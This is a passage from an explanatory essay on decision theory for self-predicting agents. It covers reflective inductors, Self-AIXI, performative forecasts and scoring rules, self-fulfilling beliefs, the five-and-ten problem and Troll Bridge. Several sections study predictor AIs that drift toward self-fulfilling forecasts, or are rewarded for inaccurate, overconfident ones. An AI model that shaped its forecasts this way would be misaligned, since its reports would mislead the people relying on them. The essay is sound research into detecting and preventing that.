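| eats, leaves | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the first day, if the answer were no, the dieter would eat and the forecast would be 0.9, so the answer should have been yes. If the answer were yes, she would leave the cake and the forecast would be 0.3, so the answer should have been no. The only consistent solution is to answer yes with probability 2/3, which gives a forecast of 0.3 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.5. On the second day the forecast is 0.6, so she leaves the cake, which rules out the program that always eats. From then on, the forecast and her actual chance of eating are both one half.

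The beach-goer's inductor also settles on one half, but an observer who computes its exact forecast can predict every trip. An observer who knows the dieter's program and the exact forecast can't do better than one half, because her choice depends on an answer that really is random.

A program can find out a forecast to any accuracy it likes by repeatedly halving the range. Ten questions narrow it down to a range 1/1,024 wide. But before each bit it prints, a program has to set a limit on how many questions it will ask, and it has to do this before it asks any of them. The existence proof relies on this limit, which is also the source of one of the main differences between the reflective universal inductor and Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle:

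| | Reflective universal inductor | Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle |
|---|---|---|
| What programs can ask about | The inductor's forecasts | The output of any program that uses the oracle |
| Questions for each bit | A limit set in advance | No limit |
| Probability lost when programs get stuck | Left out of the mixture | Divided arbitrarily between 0 and 1 |
| Prior weights | The same for every agent | Can differ between agents |
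| Planning | Approximate, a finite number of steps ahead | Unlimited |

Meulemans and colleagues consider the inductor closer in spirit to Solomonoff's original, because programs that never print anything can't influence its forecasts. This is a modest advantage, since the arbitrary division doesn't prevent convergence as long as the true process never gets stuck. The limit on questions seems to matter more, because an agent using the inductor can't calculate the exact value of an unlimited plan. Asking only about forecasts may not be much of a restriction in itself, since Kusum constructs a predictor for the reflective-oracle class whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in the class.

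Cole Wyeth considers the reflective universal inductor to be halfway between Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle and logical induction. Its hypotheses can respond to the inductor's own forecasts, as traders in logical induction respond to prices. But it is a Bayesian mixture with unlimited computing power, so it lacks a logical inductor's uncertainty about unfinished calculations.

Meulemans and colleagues leave open whether a given set of weights determines only one reflective universal inductor. In a toy version, it need not. If the dieter is replaced with Demski's robot, which prints 1 if the forecast is above 1/2, and the other two programs have weights of 0.2 each, then forecasts of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are all consistent.

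### Which actions the agent predicts and which it chooses

An agent with such a predictor still needs a way to choose. In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, described Self-AIXI, which chooses one action at a time and predicts the rest. It has one mixture over environments, for predicting observations and rewards, and another over policies, for predicting its own actions. At each step, it does the following:

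1. For each action it could take now, it predicts the next observation and reward.
2. It uses the policy mixture to predict what it will do after that, and the environment mixture to predict the results.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward.
4. It updates the policy mixture on the action it took and the environment mixture on what it observed.

Suppose the blogger works this way, choosing her audience first and deciding about idea X later. Her policy mixture gives X the same probabilities as before, 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so she writes for Alice. When she decides about X, that decision is her current action, so she no longer uses her forecast of it. A post for Alice is better with X, so she includes it. This adds another post for Alice with X to her record, which raises her forecast of X given Alice above 0.9. AIXI would also write for Alice and include X,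 but it would plan both choices at the start without forecasting whether it would include X.

The reader who worried about blog posts with thirty features reported switching between predicting a choice and planning it. Self-AIXI also switches between the two, and the loop causes no trouble because each choice is only a prediction until the agent has to make it.

Meulemans and colleagues' embedded Bayesian agents replace the two mixtures with a single mixture over universes. Suppose the blogger's hypotheses are four universes, one for each possible post, with weights that fit the same habits. To evaluate writing for Alice, she sets aside the two universes in which she writes for Bob. This again gives X a probability of 0.9. Meulemans and colleagues say that such an agent acts as if its actions decide which universe it lives in.

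With a single mixture, the agent's choice can also change its beliefs about its surroundings. If a rival also writes for Alice in most universes where the blogger does, then choosing Alice raises the blogger's probability that the rival will too. Self-AIXI would update only its beliefs about its own policy.

Embedded agents can plan any number of steps ahead:

| Agent | Current action | Later actions | What its own actions are evidence about |
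|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Chosen | All planned | Nothing |
| Self-AIXI | Chosen | All predicted | Its policy |
| Embedded, one-step | Chosen | All predicted | Its policy and its surroundings |
| Embedded, k-step | Chosen | The next k − 1 planned, the rest predicted | Its policy and its surroundings |
| Embedded, full planning | Chosen | All planned | Its policy and its surroundings |

Wyeth proposes a one-step embedded agent with a reflective oracle. He argues that the choice between one mixture and two makes surprisingly little difference for this agent, because each arrangement dominates the other. An agent with separate mixtures can approximately learn that it is part of the world, and an agent with a joint mixture can learn that it isn't. The two agents differ in which hypotheses they favour at the start.

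All these designs keep most of the separation of roles. The agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, regardless of whether a belief would be good to have, and choose actions by expected reward. None of them counts the probability of its current action as a reason for or against taking it. Predictions of later actions affect the choice only by showing what each option would lead to, as they do for Professor Procrastinate.

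The no-self-prediction thesis is harder to defend. An embedded agent evaluates the option of writing for Alice using probabilities conditional on taking that option, and these are undefined if it gives the option a probability of zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", a positive probability for every possible history and action. So the agent needs probabilities for its current options in order to evaluate them, whereas Levi saw no useful role for such probabilities. Their role is small, though, because they don't directly determine which option comes out best.

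### Accurate predictions and good choices

If the agent's mixture has a grain of truth, its forecasts of both its observations and its own actions converge to the true probabilities, except on a set of histories with total probability 0. Meulemans and colleagues also apply Solomonoff's bound to the total extra loss. The bound depends on the prior weight of the true universe. But that universe contains the agent, so changing the prior weights can change the agent's behavior and therefore what it has to predict.

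Meulemans and colleagues prove the grain of truth here instead of just assuming it. They show that with a reflective oracle, the class of universes contains the embedded agents that reason with it, whether they plan a fixed number of steps ahead or without limit, provided that a program with the oracle can also simulate their surroundings. For the reflective universal inductor, they prove the same for agents that plan a finite number of steps ahead and pick an action whose value is within some small margin of the best.

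Accurate self-prediction doesn't guarantee good choices. Catt and colleagues set out to prove that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. The idea is that the agent improves on its predicted behaviour by one step, learns to predict the improved behaviour, and improves on that, until it is in effect planning far ahead. They also compared computable approximations of the two agents, and the Self-AIXI version did better in three environments and equally well in two others.

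Their proof needs two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among its hypotheses. They suggest adding it with some weight, as the dieter tried to do, but changing the mixture also changes the policy. Reflective oracles and the reflective universal inductor both provide ways to satisfy this assumption. The second assumption is that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that taking an untried action wouldn't lead to situations where the agent expects to behave much worse than it could. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this holds except in some exotic cases.

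Wyeth thinks that this second assumption nearly assumes the conclusion, and gives a counterexample called "sink or swim". An agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the island is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks there is only a 30% chance that it would swim after jumping in, it values jumping at 0.3, so it stays put and never learns that it would have swum.

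Meulemans and colleagues have since disproved the conjecture. For any fixed number of planning steps, they construct a computable environment and a Solomonoff-style prior in which the agent has a grain of truth but never learns to act optimally by its own beliefs. Wyeth tried to replace the assumption with a clearer one, that the agent is nearly certain it will act as it really would. He has marked his theorem as broken because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't take.

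The agent approaches the policy that is best according to its own beliefs if it plans further and further ahead while its margin of error shrinks to zero. But the further ahead an agent plans, the more of its later actions it assumes it will control. Because of that assumption, the swimmer gets across the water, but the robot goes back into the radioactive room. Wyeth suspects that some such trade-off is unavoidable.

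### When several agents predict one another

If several embedded agents share a world, each one's hypotheses have to include the others, who have beliefs about it in turn. Given a grain of truth, they all learn to predict what they will observe of one another. Meulemans and colleagues call the result a subjective embedded equilibrium, which has two conditions:

1. Each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its actions are evidence of.
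2. Each agent's beliefs give the right probabilities for everything that actually happens.

In an approximate equilibrium, the probabilities in the second condition may be off by up to ε. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with unlimited planning reach an approximate equilibrium when they play the same game repeatedly, see each other's past moves and know their own rewards. Each agent's mixture must have a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty. For any ε, there is a time after which the agents are in such an equilibrium with a probability greater than 1 − ε. If the agents observe different things, a similar result holds for a version of the equilibrium that allows for private information. Agents that use the reflective universal inductor also reach this version, with nearly optimal policies, if they keep extending their plans and reducing their errors.

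Game theorists had already proved that Bayesian agents that treat their actions as inputs come close to a Nash equilibrium in repeated games, again given a grain of truth. Subjective embedded equilibria allow outcomes that Nash equilibria do not, including cooperation between two exact copies in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues also show that agents who all share the same mixture come close to a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the agents agree about what would happen if one of them acted differently.

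Outside repeated games with known rewards, reaching a subjective embedded equilibrium means much less. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies can form one if the agents have suitable beliefs, because nothing tests an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes. For example, suppose an agent never leaves its island because it wrongly believes the water is deadly. It is in equilibrium, and all its predictions about what it will see and do are correct.

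## The case that some beliefs about oneself are choices

Self-AIXI and the embedded agents predict first and choose afterwards. Some philosophers and researchers think this order does not hold when a belief helps to make itself true. If someone speaks up at a meeting because she believed she would, coming to believe it may have been how she decided.

### Bets and pledges

Anna Salamon (2024), in *Believing In*, gives a mild version of this view. At a test session for CFAR, an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, she asked volunteers to write down something they believed. She wanted to discuss how the world would look if each belief were true or false, but people wrote things like "the environment" and "kindness". At the time she thought they didn't know what a belief was, but she now thinks there are two useful states of mind with nearly the same name.

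An ordinary belief is like a bet on something the belief doesn't affect, such as whether it will snow tomorrow. "Believing in" something is more like a pledge on Kickstarter, where people promise money to projects they want to see happen. Someone who believes in a bakery puts time and money into it because they expect the investment to pay off. They have a reason to invest if the bakery would be good for the village, whereas snow being nice is no reason to expect it. The baker can also be deeply committed without being very surprised if the bakery fails.

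Salamon's example of a difficult email shows how a target can differ from a forecast. She "believes in" finishing the email in three hours, and she uses this target to decide how long to spend looking for a word or rewriting a paragraph. The email would take three hours if nothing went wrong. But many things could slow her down and almost nothing could speed her up, so she forecasts a longer time and can plan her evening around that.

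Salamon expects to miss the target, so it isn't a fixed point. It works more like the stored image that Yudkowsky treats as a controller. She learned to keep targets and forecasts separate partly by spending about 20 hours on difficult games, playing to win while knowing she would probably lose. She also distinguishes "believing in" from deception by asking whether a chief executive's optimistic statement would still persuade investors if they could see how the executive arrived at it. A real commitment to a plan worth backing would pass this test, but an inflated forecast wouldn't.

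Salamon mostly supports separating prediction from choice, since she lets the evidence determine the prediction and treats the choice as something else. Others hold that what one chooses is itself a prediction.

### Intentions as predictions

The philosopher David Velleman defended this stronger view in *Practical Reflection* (1989). He thinks an intention is a person's belief that they will do something, adopted because they want it to come true. The belief then helps bring about the act because people want to understand what they are doing. Someone who expects to walk to the shop and then finds himself turning the other way no longer makes sense to himself, so his expectation gives him an extra motive to keep walking there.

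Velleman's walker has good evidence that he will go to the shop, because he knows that expecting to go will help get him there. But if he had expected to stay at home, he would have had equally good evidence for that. Velleman calls this "epistemic freedom", meaning that the person may adopt any of several incompatible beliefs, because each would supply its own evidence.

Hieronymi's walker, with the neuroscientists' chip in her brain, has no such freedom, because her forecast would come true even if she stopped believing it. Velleman can therefore agree with Hieronymi that knowing what one will do isn't always deciding to do it. He only needs the two to be the same when the forecast's truth depends on the agent believing it.

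*On decision-prediction fixed points* reaches a similar position from decision theory. If a good enough prediction of oneself amounts to a decision, then someone who has decided, and who doesn't suffer from weakness of will, should also have correctly predicted their next act. In the post's example of self-confidence, people who think they are competent try to improve and become more competent, while people who think they are incompetent get worse because they don't try. Either belief comes true, so the post recommends choosing the more productive one.

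Part of the post's argument rests on Löb's theorem, under which a formal system that proves "if this statement is provable, then it is true" also proves the statement. The post suggests that an agent that believes "if I believe X, then X" must eventually believe X, but may choose among such beliefs in the meantime. The theorem doesn't really support this freedom. A system that proved such a conditional for going to the gym and another for staying at home would have to prove both conclusions and contradict itself. Probabilities support it better, because the gym-goer's inductor can consistently settle on either forecast.

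Commenters objected that someone can know exactly what they will do and still wish they would do something else. One described a human as two agents, one that writes blog posts and another that likes lying in bed and has at least partial control of the body. The post's author answered that weakness of will is a failure to predict oneself. That seems wrong for White's gambler, who predicts himself very well and goes to the track anyway. The argument works only for an agent whose predictions control what it does.

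According to active inference, the theory that Yudkowsky argues against, brains work this way. Its proponents hold that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and reduces any mismatch by revising the prediction or by changing the world. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes move the arm until those sensations arrive. They treat wanting as a kind of expectation too, since an animal expects to be warm and fed and acts to keep that expectation true. *Agents as webs of beliefs* draws on this theory in treating beliefs, goals and actions as three aspects of one phenomenon. Another 2026 proposal applies the idea to language models, treating their outputs as predictions that affect the world.

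Some versions of active inference use two probability distributions, one for what the agent prefers to observe and one for what it predicts it will observe. The agent acts to bring the second close to the first. The preferred distribution guides the agent's actions and doesn't have to match the evidence, so a critic could fairly call it a goal written as a probability distribution.

### Two forecasts that both come true

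If each of several predictions would come true if the agent made it, something has to determine which one the agent makes. One of Salamon's examples is a party that could become a dance party. Suppose a guest wonders whether she will start the dancing. If her probability is 0.9, she stands near the speakers, catches her friends' eyes, and starts it nine times out of ten. If her probability is 0.1, she sits on the sofa and starts it one time in ten. The evening is worth 11 to her if she starts the dancing and 1 if she doesn't (the figures are invented). Her expected value is therefore 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10 with the first forecast and 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2 with the second.

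As with Demski's robot, her record will confirm whichever forecast she makes, so more evidence won't tell her which to choose.

She might hope that a finer measure of accuracy would separate them. Forecasters often use a scoring rule, which awards points based on the forecast and the outcome. A rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the highest average score only by reporting the true probability. The quadratic rule, for example, awards 1 − (p − y)² points, where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Adding a bonus point whenever the event happens keeps the rule strictly proper, because a forecaster who can't affect the event can't affect the bonus.

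| Strictly proper rule | Average score at 0.9 | Average score at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Quadratic, plus 1 if she starts the dancing | 1.81 | 1.01 |
| Quadratic, plus 1 if she doesn't | 1.01 | 1.81 |

The plain rule gives a tie, and the other two break it in opposite directions, though all three are equally good at testing a weather forecaster. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and Hudson, 2022) proves that for either outcome of a yes-or-no question, some strictly proper rule favours the fixed points that make that outcome more likely. The guest could use the second rule, but she would be choosing it because she wants to dance.

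### When an inaccurate forecast scores best

More surprisingly, scoring rules may not reward predicting a fixed point at all, even when there is only one. Suppose someone goes running on 30% of mornings if she is certain that she won't and on 80% if she is certain that she will, with the frequency rising linearly in between. Her prediction-action map is f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, and its only fixed point is 0.6. The table shows her average penalty, (p − y)², which the quadratic rule subtracts from 1.

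| Forecast | Actual chance of running | Penalty for a wrong forecast | Penalty for uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

If p is the forecast and q is the actual chance, the average penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, a penalty that even a perfect forecaster would incur. A weather forecaster can reduce only the first term, but the runner can also reduce the second by making her behaviour more predictable. She therefore gets the best score by claiming to be certain, although she knows the true chance would then be 80%.

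Oesterheld, Treutlein and Hudson explain the incentive by comparing the forecaster to a trader. Suppose the trader holds 100 shares that each pay $1 if the event happens, and the event has a 60% chance. Buying one more share at 62 cents would raise the chance to 61%. On average, the trader loses a cent on the new share but gains a dollar on the old ones, so buying it makes sense even though it is overpriced.

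Other common scoring rules have the same problem. The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so it never rewards false certainty in a case like this. But the runner's best-scoring forecast is still about 0.82, even though her chance of running would then be about 0.71.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the problem is general. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point other than complete certainty, there is a map that has only that fixed point and on which some inaccurate forecast scores better than it. For smooth maps drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0. They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with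 randomly generated linear maps. In the 948 runs that finished, the average Euclidean distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

With only two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects them, one can design a scoring rule that keeps the highest-scoring forecast as close to the truth as one likes. But the stakes must then vary enormously between probabilities, so a forecaster might lose millions for a mistake near 2/3 and only a few cents for the same mistake near 1/2. Even this rule favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

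A different kind of score would remove the incentive. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes penalising only an estimate of how far the forecast is from the actual probabilities. If the runner makes the same forecast p on two independent mornings, with outcomes y₁ and y₂, then (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages to (p − q)². This is the first part of her penalty without the second, so her best forecast is 0.6. But at the party, both 0.9 and 0.1 get a perfect score of zero, however good or bad the resulting evening is.

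A forecaster can also treat the actual chance as given, change the forecast to match it, and repeat. If the runner starts with a forecast of 1, her next forecasts are 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and so on, approaching 0.6. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* studies a way of training AI systems that works similarly, because it adjusts each prediction as if the prediction had no effect on the world. This makes honest forecasts more likely, but if there are several fixed points, which one the forecaster reaches depends partly on the starting point.

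Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose forecasts of a bank run affect whether readers withdraw their money. Their map from the forecast to the resulting probability of a run has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Repeatedly adjusting the forecast to match the resulting probability leads from 0.5 down to 0.1, and from 0.7 up to 0.9. Under the quadratic scoring rule, honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both score 0.91, but announcing that a run is certain scores about 0.95, because the announcement makes a run about 95% likely.

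### Choices that nobody makes

In 2019, Demski wrote *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a machine that predicts anything its users ask about, and its answers change what they do. Readers argued about whether such a machine would search for self-fulfilling answers. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, thought it wouldn't by default. He argued that learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data, and that a machine has no access to its prediction until it has finished making it.

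Demski replied that nobody has to look for a fixed point to reach one. Suppose someone often asks the machine what they are going to do, and tends to do what it predicts if they can see how. The machine learns from their behaviour, which becomes more regular, so its next predictions are more accurate. Eventually, the machine mostly makes the predictions that work best as suggestions. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a simpler route, in which puzzled users keep asking the same question. Each time, the machine takes its previous answer into account, until its answer stops changing.

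A commenter on Maxwell's post showed that a small asymmetry can decide the result. Suppose that when the machine predicts A, A happens 99% of the time and B happens otherwise, but when it predicts B, B always happens. The machine doesn't account for the effect of its predictions. It learns how often each outcome occurs and predicts each one at about that rate. Because predicting A sometimes leads to B but predicting B never leads to A, the machine ends up predicting B nearly always. This would happen even if A were worth 10 to its users and B were worth 2.

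Honest forecasters can drift in the same way. In *FixDT*, Demski imagines a news network that forecasts bank runs. There are always slightly more runs than it forecasts, so it keeps raising its forecasts, which causes more runs. Its executives then tell reporters to cut every honest figure by 10%. Demski compares this cut to active inference, which skews beliefs towards success, and doubts that the published figures would still be probabilities. Viewers might also notice the cut and correct for it.

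He calls a fixed point attractive if a forecast near it produces an outcome even nearer, and repulsive if the outcome is further away. In the newspaper example, 0.1 and 0.9 are attractive and 0.6 is repulsive. An agent can probably learn attractive fixed points, since forecasts that move towards them keep turning out more accurate. Repulsive ones seem unlearnable, which is a problem if the best fixed point is repulsive.

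A reviewer of the essay saw no harm in settling for attractive beliefs about oneself, and described an agent watching two switches. One switch does what the agent expects and the other behaves like a fair coin, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If one switch keeps matching its forecasts while the other looks random, the agent learns that it controls the one that matches. It can then choose between two self-fulfilling forecasts for that switch.

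### Whether this is planning under another name

FixDT requires the agent's beliefs to be a fixed point, and requires the agent to choose the fixed point with the highest expected utility. The party guest would therefore adopt 0.9.

A defender of separation can reply that this is just planning. The guest compares 10 with 2 and picks the larger number, just as a chess program picks the move with the highest score. The guest uses accuracy to rule out some forecasts and value to choose among the rest, and this is still planning even if the result is called a belief. Demski comes close to granting this when he considers wiring a robot's motors so that they skew its forecasts towards success. If the motors are going to affect the choice, he says, they might as well be wired to produce the best decision based on the robot's beliefs, which would be ordinary decision theory again.

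The defender can also say that the guest should do this by making two conditional forecasts, that she will start the dancing with probability 0.9 if she plans to and with probability 0.1 if she doesn't. Boeken and colleagues prove that a conditional forecast can be correct where no unconditional forecast is. In their example, officials impose social distancing if a forecast gives a large outbreak a probability above one half, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. No unconditional forecast is correct, but the forecast "an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it" is correct whatever the officials do. The forecast must affect the outcome only through the condition. If the guest's forecasts affect whether she starts the dancing only through her plan, they don't depend on each other or on what she wants, and she can use them to choose a plan.

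*Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?* goes further and questions whether there is anything special to explain. "I will go to the beach this evening" is true if the speaker goes, just as "it will rain this evening" is true if it rains. This comparison is right about what makes the sentences true, but it doesn't settle which probability to adopt. Rain doesn't respond to the forecast, so the map from the forecast to the probability of rain is flat and has one fixed point. The beach sentence is similar if the speaker's plan determines whether she goes, whatever she believes. If her belief determines whether she goes, there may be two accurate forecasts.

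That is also the best answer to the objection that choosing a belief is just planning under another name. The conditional forecasts need a plan between the belief and the act, and Demski's robot has none because its motor responds directly to its beliefs. The robot could compare the two fixed points as a planner would, but it carries out its choice by adopting a belief, with no further decision to make. Velleman thinks people are like this too, because he thinks an intention is a belief of this kind.

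Yudkowsky's main reason for the firewall, that expectations chosen for their benefits are unreliable, also doesn't apply here. If the guest adopts 0.9 because she would enjoy the dancing, her chance of starting it really is 0.9, and she can rely on that number when she decides which shoes to wear. Separation of roles still holds as a claim about standards, since accuracy gives her no reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.1. It is much less convincing as a claim that the belief and the plan must be different things.

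The guest needs to be right about her map. Suppose she adopts 0.9 at ten parties and starts the dancing at only three. Then 0.9 was never a fixed point, and her forecast was the wishful thinking that the firewall is meant to prevent. She can find this mistake in her record because she acted on the forecast. If she had instead wrongly ruled out 0.9 and spent all ten evenings on the sofa with a forecast of 0.1, her record would have looked accurate.

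## What to predict about actions never taken

An agent that chooses between two options by comparing their expected outcomes needs a forecast for each. It then takes only one option, so experience can correct only that option's forecast. If the other forecast is too low, the agent may keep avoiding that option and never learn that the forecast was wrong.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent that wants only money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) gives this agent a logical inductor and a rule. Each day, the agent looks up the inductor's estimates of how much it will get if it takes the five and if it takes the ten. It takes the five if the first estimate is higher, and otherwise takes the ten. With some logical inductors, the agent takes the five every day forever, although one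 would expect it to learn to take the ten.

The trouble comes from conditional bets, which count only if some condition holds. A trader can build one out of ordinary shares. Suppose a share of "the agent takes the ten" costs 2 cents and a share of "the agent takes the ten and gets $10" costs 1 cent, so the second sentence has a probability of one half given the first. The trader buys one share of the second and sells half a share of the first, which costs nothing overall. If the agent takes the ten, the trader gains 50 cents if the agent gets $10 and loses 50 cents otherwise. If the agent takes the five, both kinds of share are worthless and the trader breaks even.

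Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that the five will bring $5 and that the ten, if the agent takes it, will bring nothing. The other traders are too poor to move these prices much, so the agent compares $5 with $0 and takes the five. The rich trader was right about the five, and its bets about the ten are void, so it loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. A rival who knows what the ten is worth can't profit, because its bets about the ten are void too. No trader exploits the market, so the market satisfies the logical induction criterion.

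This is odd, because it is a theorem that the agent gets $10 if it takes the ten. The inductor learns to price that theorem near $1, but it also learns to price "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" near $1, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. The agent's rule instead uses a conditional probability, which is a ratio of two prices that both approach zero, and that ratio can stay wrong forever.

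Eisenstat pointed out in a comment that an inductor avoids this mistake if its prices are consistent with one another on each day and it gives probability 1 to everything already proved. A universal inductor conditioned on the theorems so far does both. Once the payoff rule is among those theorems, the inductor gives zero probability to taking the ten and getting nothing, so it values the ten correctly as long as it gives some probability to taking it. But this works only if the agent can prove in time what each option leads to. If the ten might be counterfeit, the agent has to learn from experience, which it doesn't get because it never takes the ten.

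Another commenter suggested adding traders who would keep the probability of every action above some minimum. Eisenstat replied that expecting an action isn't enough, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the ten. He granted that the rich trader is a worst case, which theorists use because the ordinary behaviour of these markets is hard to analyse. But he thought problems found this way would probably turn up in real systems too.

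### Making the agent try everything

The usual remedy is exploration, which means occasionally taking every option, even one that looks bad. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes the ten whenever the inductor's probability that it will do so falls below some small number, say 1%. The same rule applies to the five. Otherwise, the agent compares the two forecasts as before. Like the beach-goer, it uses its inductor's prices instead of a coin, and the price of "the agent takes the ten" can't stay below 1 cent for the same reason as in that example.

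So the agent keeps trying the ten, the bets about it are settled, and the rich trader goes broke. The agent learns to take the ten nearly always. It still explores the five, but the share of days when it does so keeps returning to about 1% or less.

Exploration is dangerous if one of the options is disastrous. An agent that has a 1% chance of trying the disastrous option at each decision has a 63% chance of trying it at least once in 100 decisions.

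Garrabrant thinks a larger problem is that exploring an action can have different results from choosing it. Suppose the agent also gets a bonus of $100 times the inductor's probability that it will take the five. The inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so on any given day the bonus is the same whichever bill the agent takes.

| The agent's habit | Probability of the five | Total if it takes the five | Total if it takes the ten |
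|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always the five | 0.99 | $104 | $109 |
| Nearly always the ten | 0.01 | $6 | $11 |

Whatever its habit, the agent finds that the ten brings $5 more, so it ends up taking the ten and getting about $11 a day. An agent in the habit of taking the five would get about $104. A causal decision theorist could say that the ten is still the right choice, because today's choice doesn't affect today's bonus. But exploration shows only what happens when the agent departs from its present habit without warning, so it gives no information about the other habit.

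Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove a general result of this kind about agents that learn each action's value from the rewards they receive. Such an agent can settle only on a policy whose actions are best given that it has that policy. Always taking the five isn't such a policy, because an agent that everyone expects to take the five does better by taking the ten.

### The troll under the bridge

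Exploration can also give an agent a reason to avoid a good option. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski presents an example that comes mostly from Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying on its own side. If it crosses for a dumb reason, such as exploring at random or relying on inconsistent logic, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. The bridge is safe if the agent crosses because crossing is a good idea.

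The agent faces this choice again and again. It explores occasionally, otherwise takes the option with the higher expected value, and believes whatever it can prove. It can reason about itself as follows:

1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, and crosses anyway.
2. It knows that staying is worth 0, so it can't have crossed because crossing looked better.
3. It must therefore have been exploring, or else its logic is inconsistent.
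4. Either way, the troll blows up the bridge, so crossing does lead to −10.

The agent has now shown that if it can prove that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that crossing leads to −10, so it doesn't cross. It crosses only when exploring, and then the troll blows up the bridge.

The agent is certain that crossing would go badly, so it isn't weighing a risk. Demski notes that the argument works just as well if the agent would lose only a millionth of a point in the explosion. An agent that thought its logic was probably sound should accept that risk for a gain of 10.

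One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent that would cross only if its logic had failed should expect crossing to go badly. Demski replied that a chess player has to judge a move by working out what would follow from it. A player who instead rejects a move by thinking "I'd have to be crazy to play that, so the rest of my moves would be terrible" may be reasoning in a circle, since the move may look crazy only because the player avoids it. The belief that the ten is worthless persists in much the same way.

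Demski also says that an agent with a logical inductor could cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then one day find the proof and stop. He leaves out the proof of this claim, and some readers doubt it. A real agent searches through only finitely many proofs, whereas Löb's theorem in its usual form concerns proofs of any length. Versions of the theorem exist for limited searches, but someone would have to check that one of them applies here. The argument is stronger for an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

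An agent that only tallies its rewards, without proving anything, can avoid this problem. If its initial estimate of the reward for crossing is high enough, it crosses, finds the bridge safe and keeps crossing.

Agents that do reason by proof can't simply give up exploring. Many of them rely on a similar mechanism called the chicken rule, which tells an agent to take an action as soon as it proves that it won't. Without such a rule, the agent could prove that taking the ten leads to nothing, take the five because of that proof, and so make the proved statement true. But the troll can punish an agent for following the rule. Demski thinks a better account of what "if the agent crossed" means may solve this, though he allows that the problem may just be too hard.

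### Asking traders about each action separately

Benson-Tilsen tries to get forecasts for every option without making the agent take them all. His inductor produces a separate set of probabilities for each possible action. It gives every trader an action as input, and the trader places its orders on the assumption that the agent takes that action. The agent then takes the action whose probabilities give the highest expected utility, and the market settles only the orders placed for that action.

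This removes one source of error, because the forecast for the ten is no longer a ratio of two tiny prices. It is well defined even if the agent is almost sure to take the five. But a trader can still forecast $5 when its input is the five and $0 when its input is the ten. The agent then takes the five, so only the trader's correct forecast is tested. Benson-Tilsen thinks his scheme probably has this weakness and offers the scheme as a natural starting point.

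### Promises instead of forecasts

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do without forecasts for untaken actions. Their agent faces a series of choices with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a "boundedly rational inductive agent" if it meets two conditions:

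- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to test it by doing what it recommends. Over these tests, the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Let the five be worth 0.5 and the ten be worth 1. One hypothesis recommends the ten and promises a reward of 1. Every test of it yields that reward, so the agent can reject it on only finitely many days. On all other days, the agent's estimate must be 1. Since its estimates can't be too high on average, its average reward must approach 1, so it must take the ten on nearly all days.

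Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding a daily auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all the money it has if that is less. The highest bidder determines what the agent does, pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance. For example, hypothesis i could get 1/(n·i²) on day n. The total paid out each day then shrinks towards zero, while each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time.

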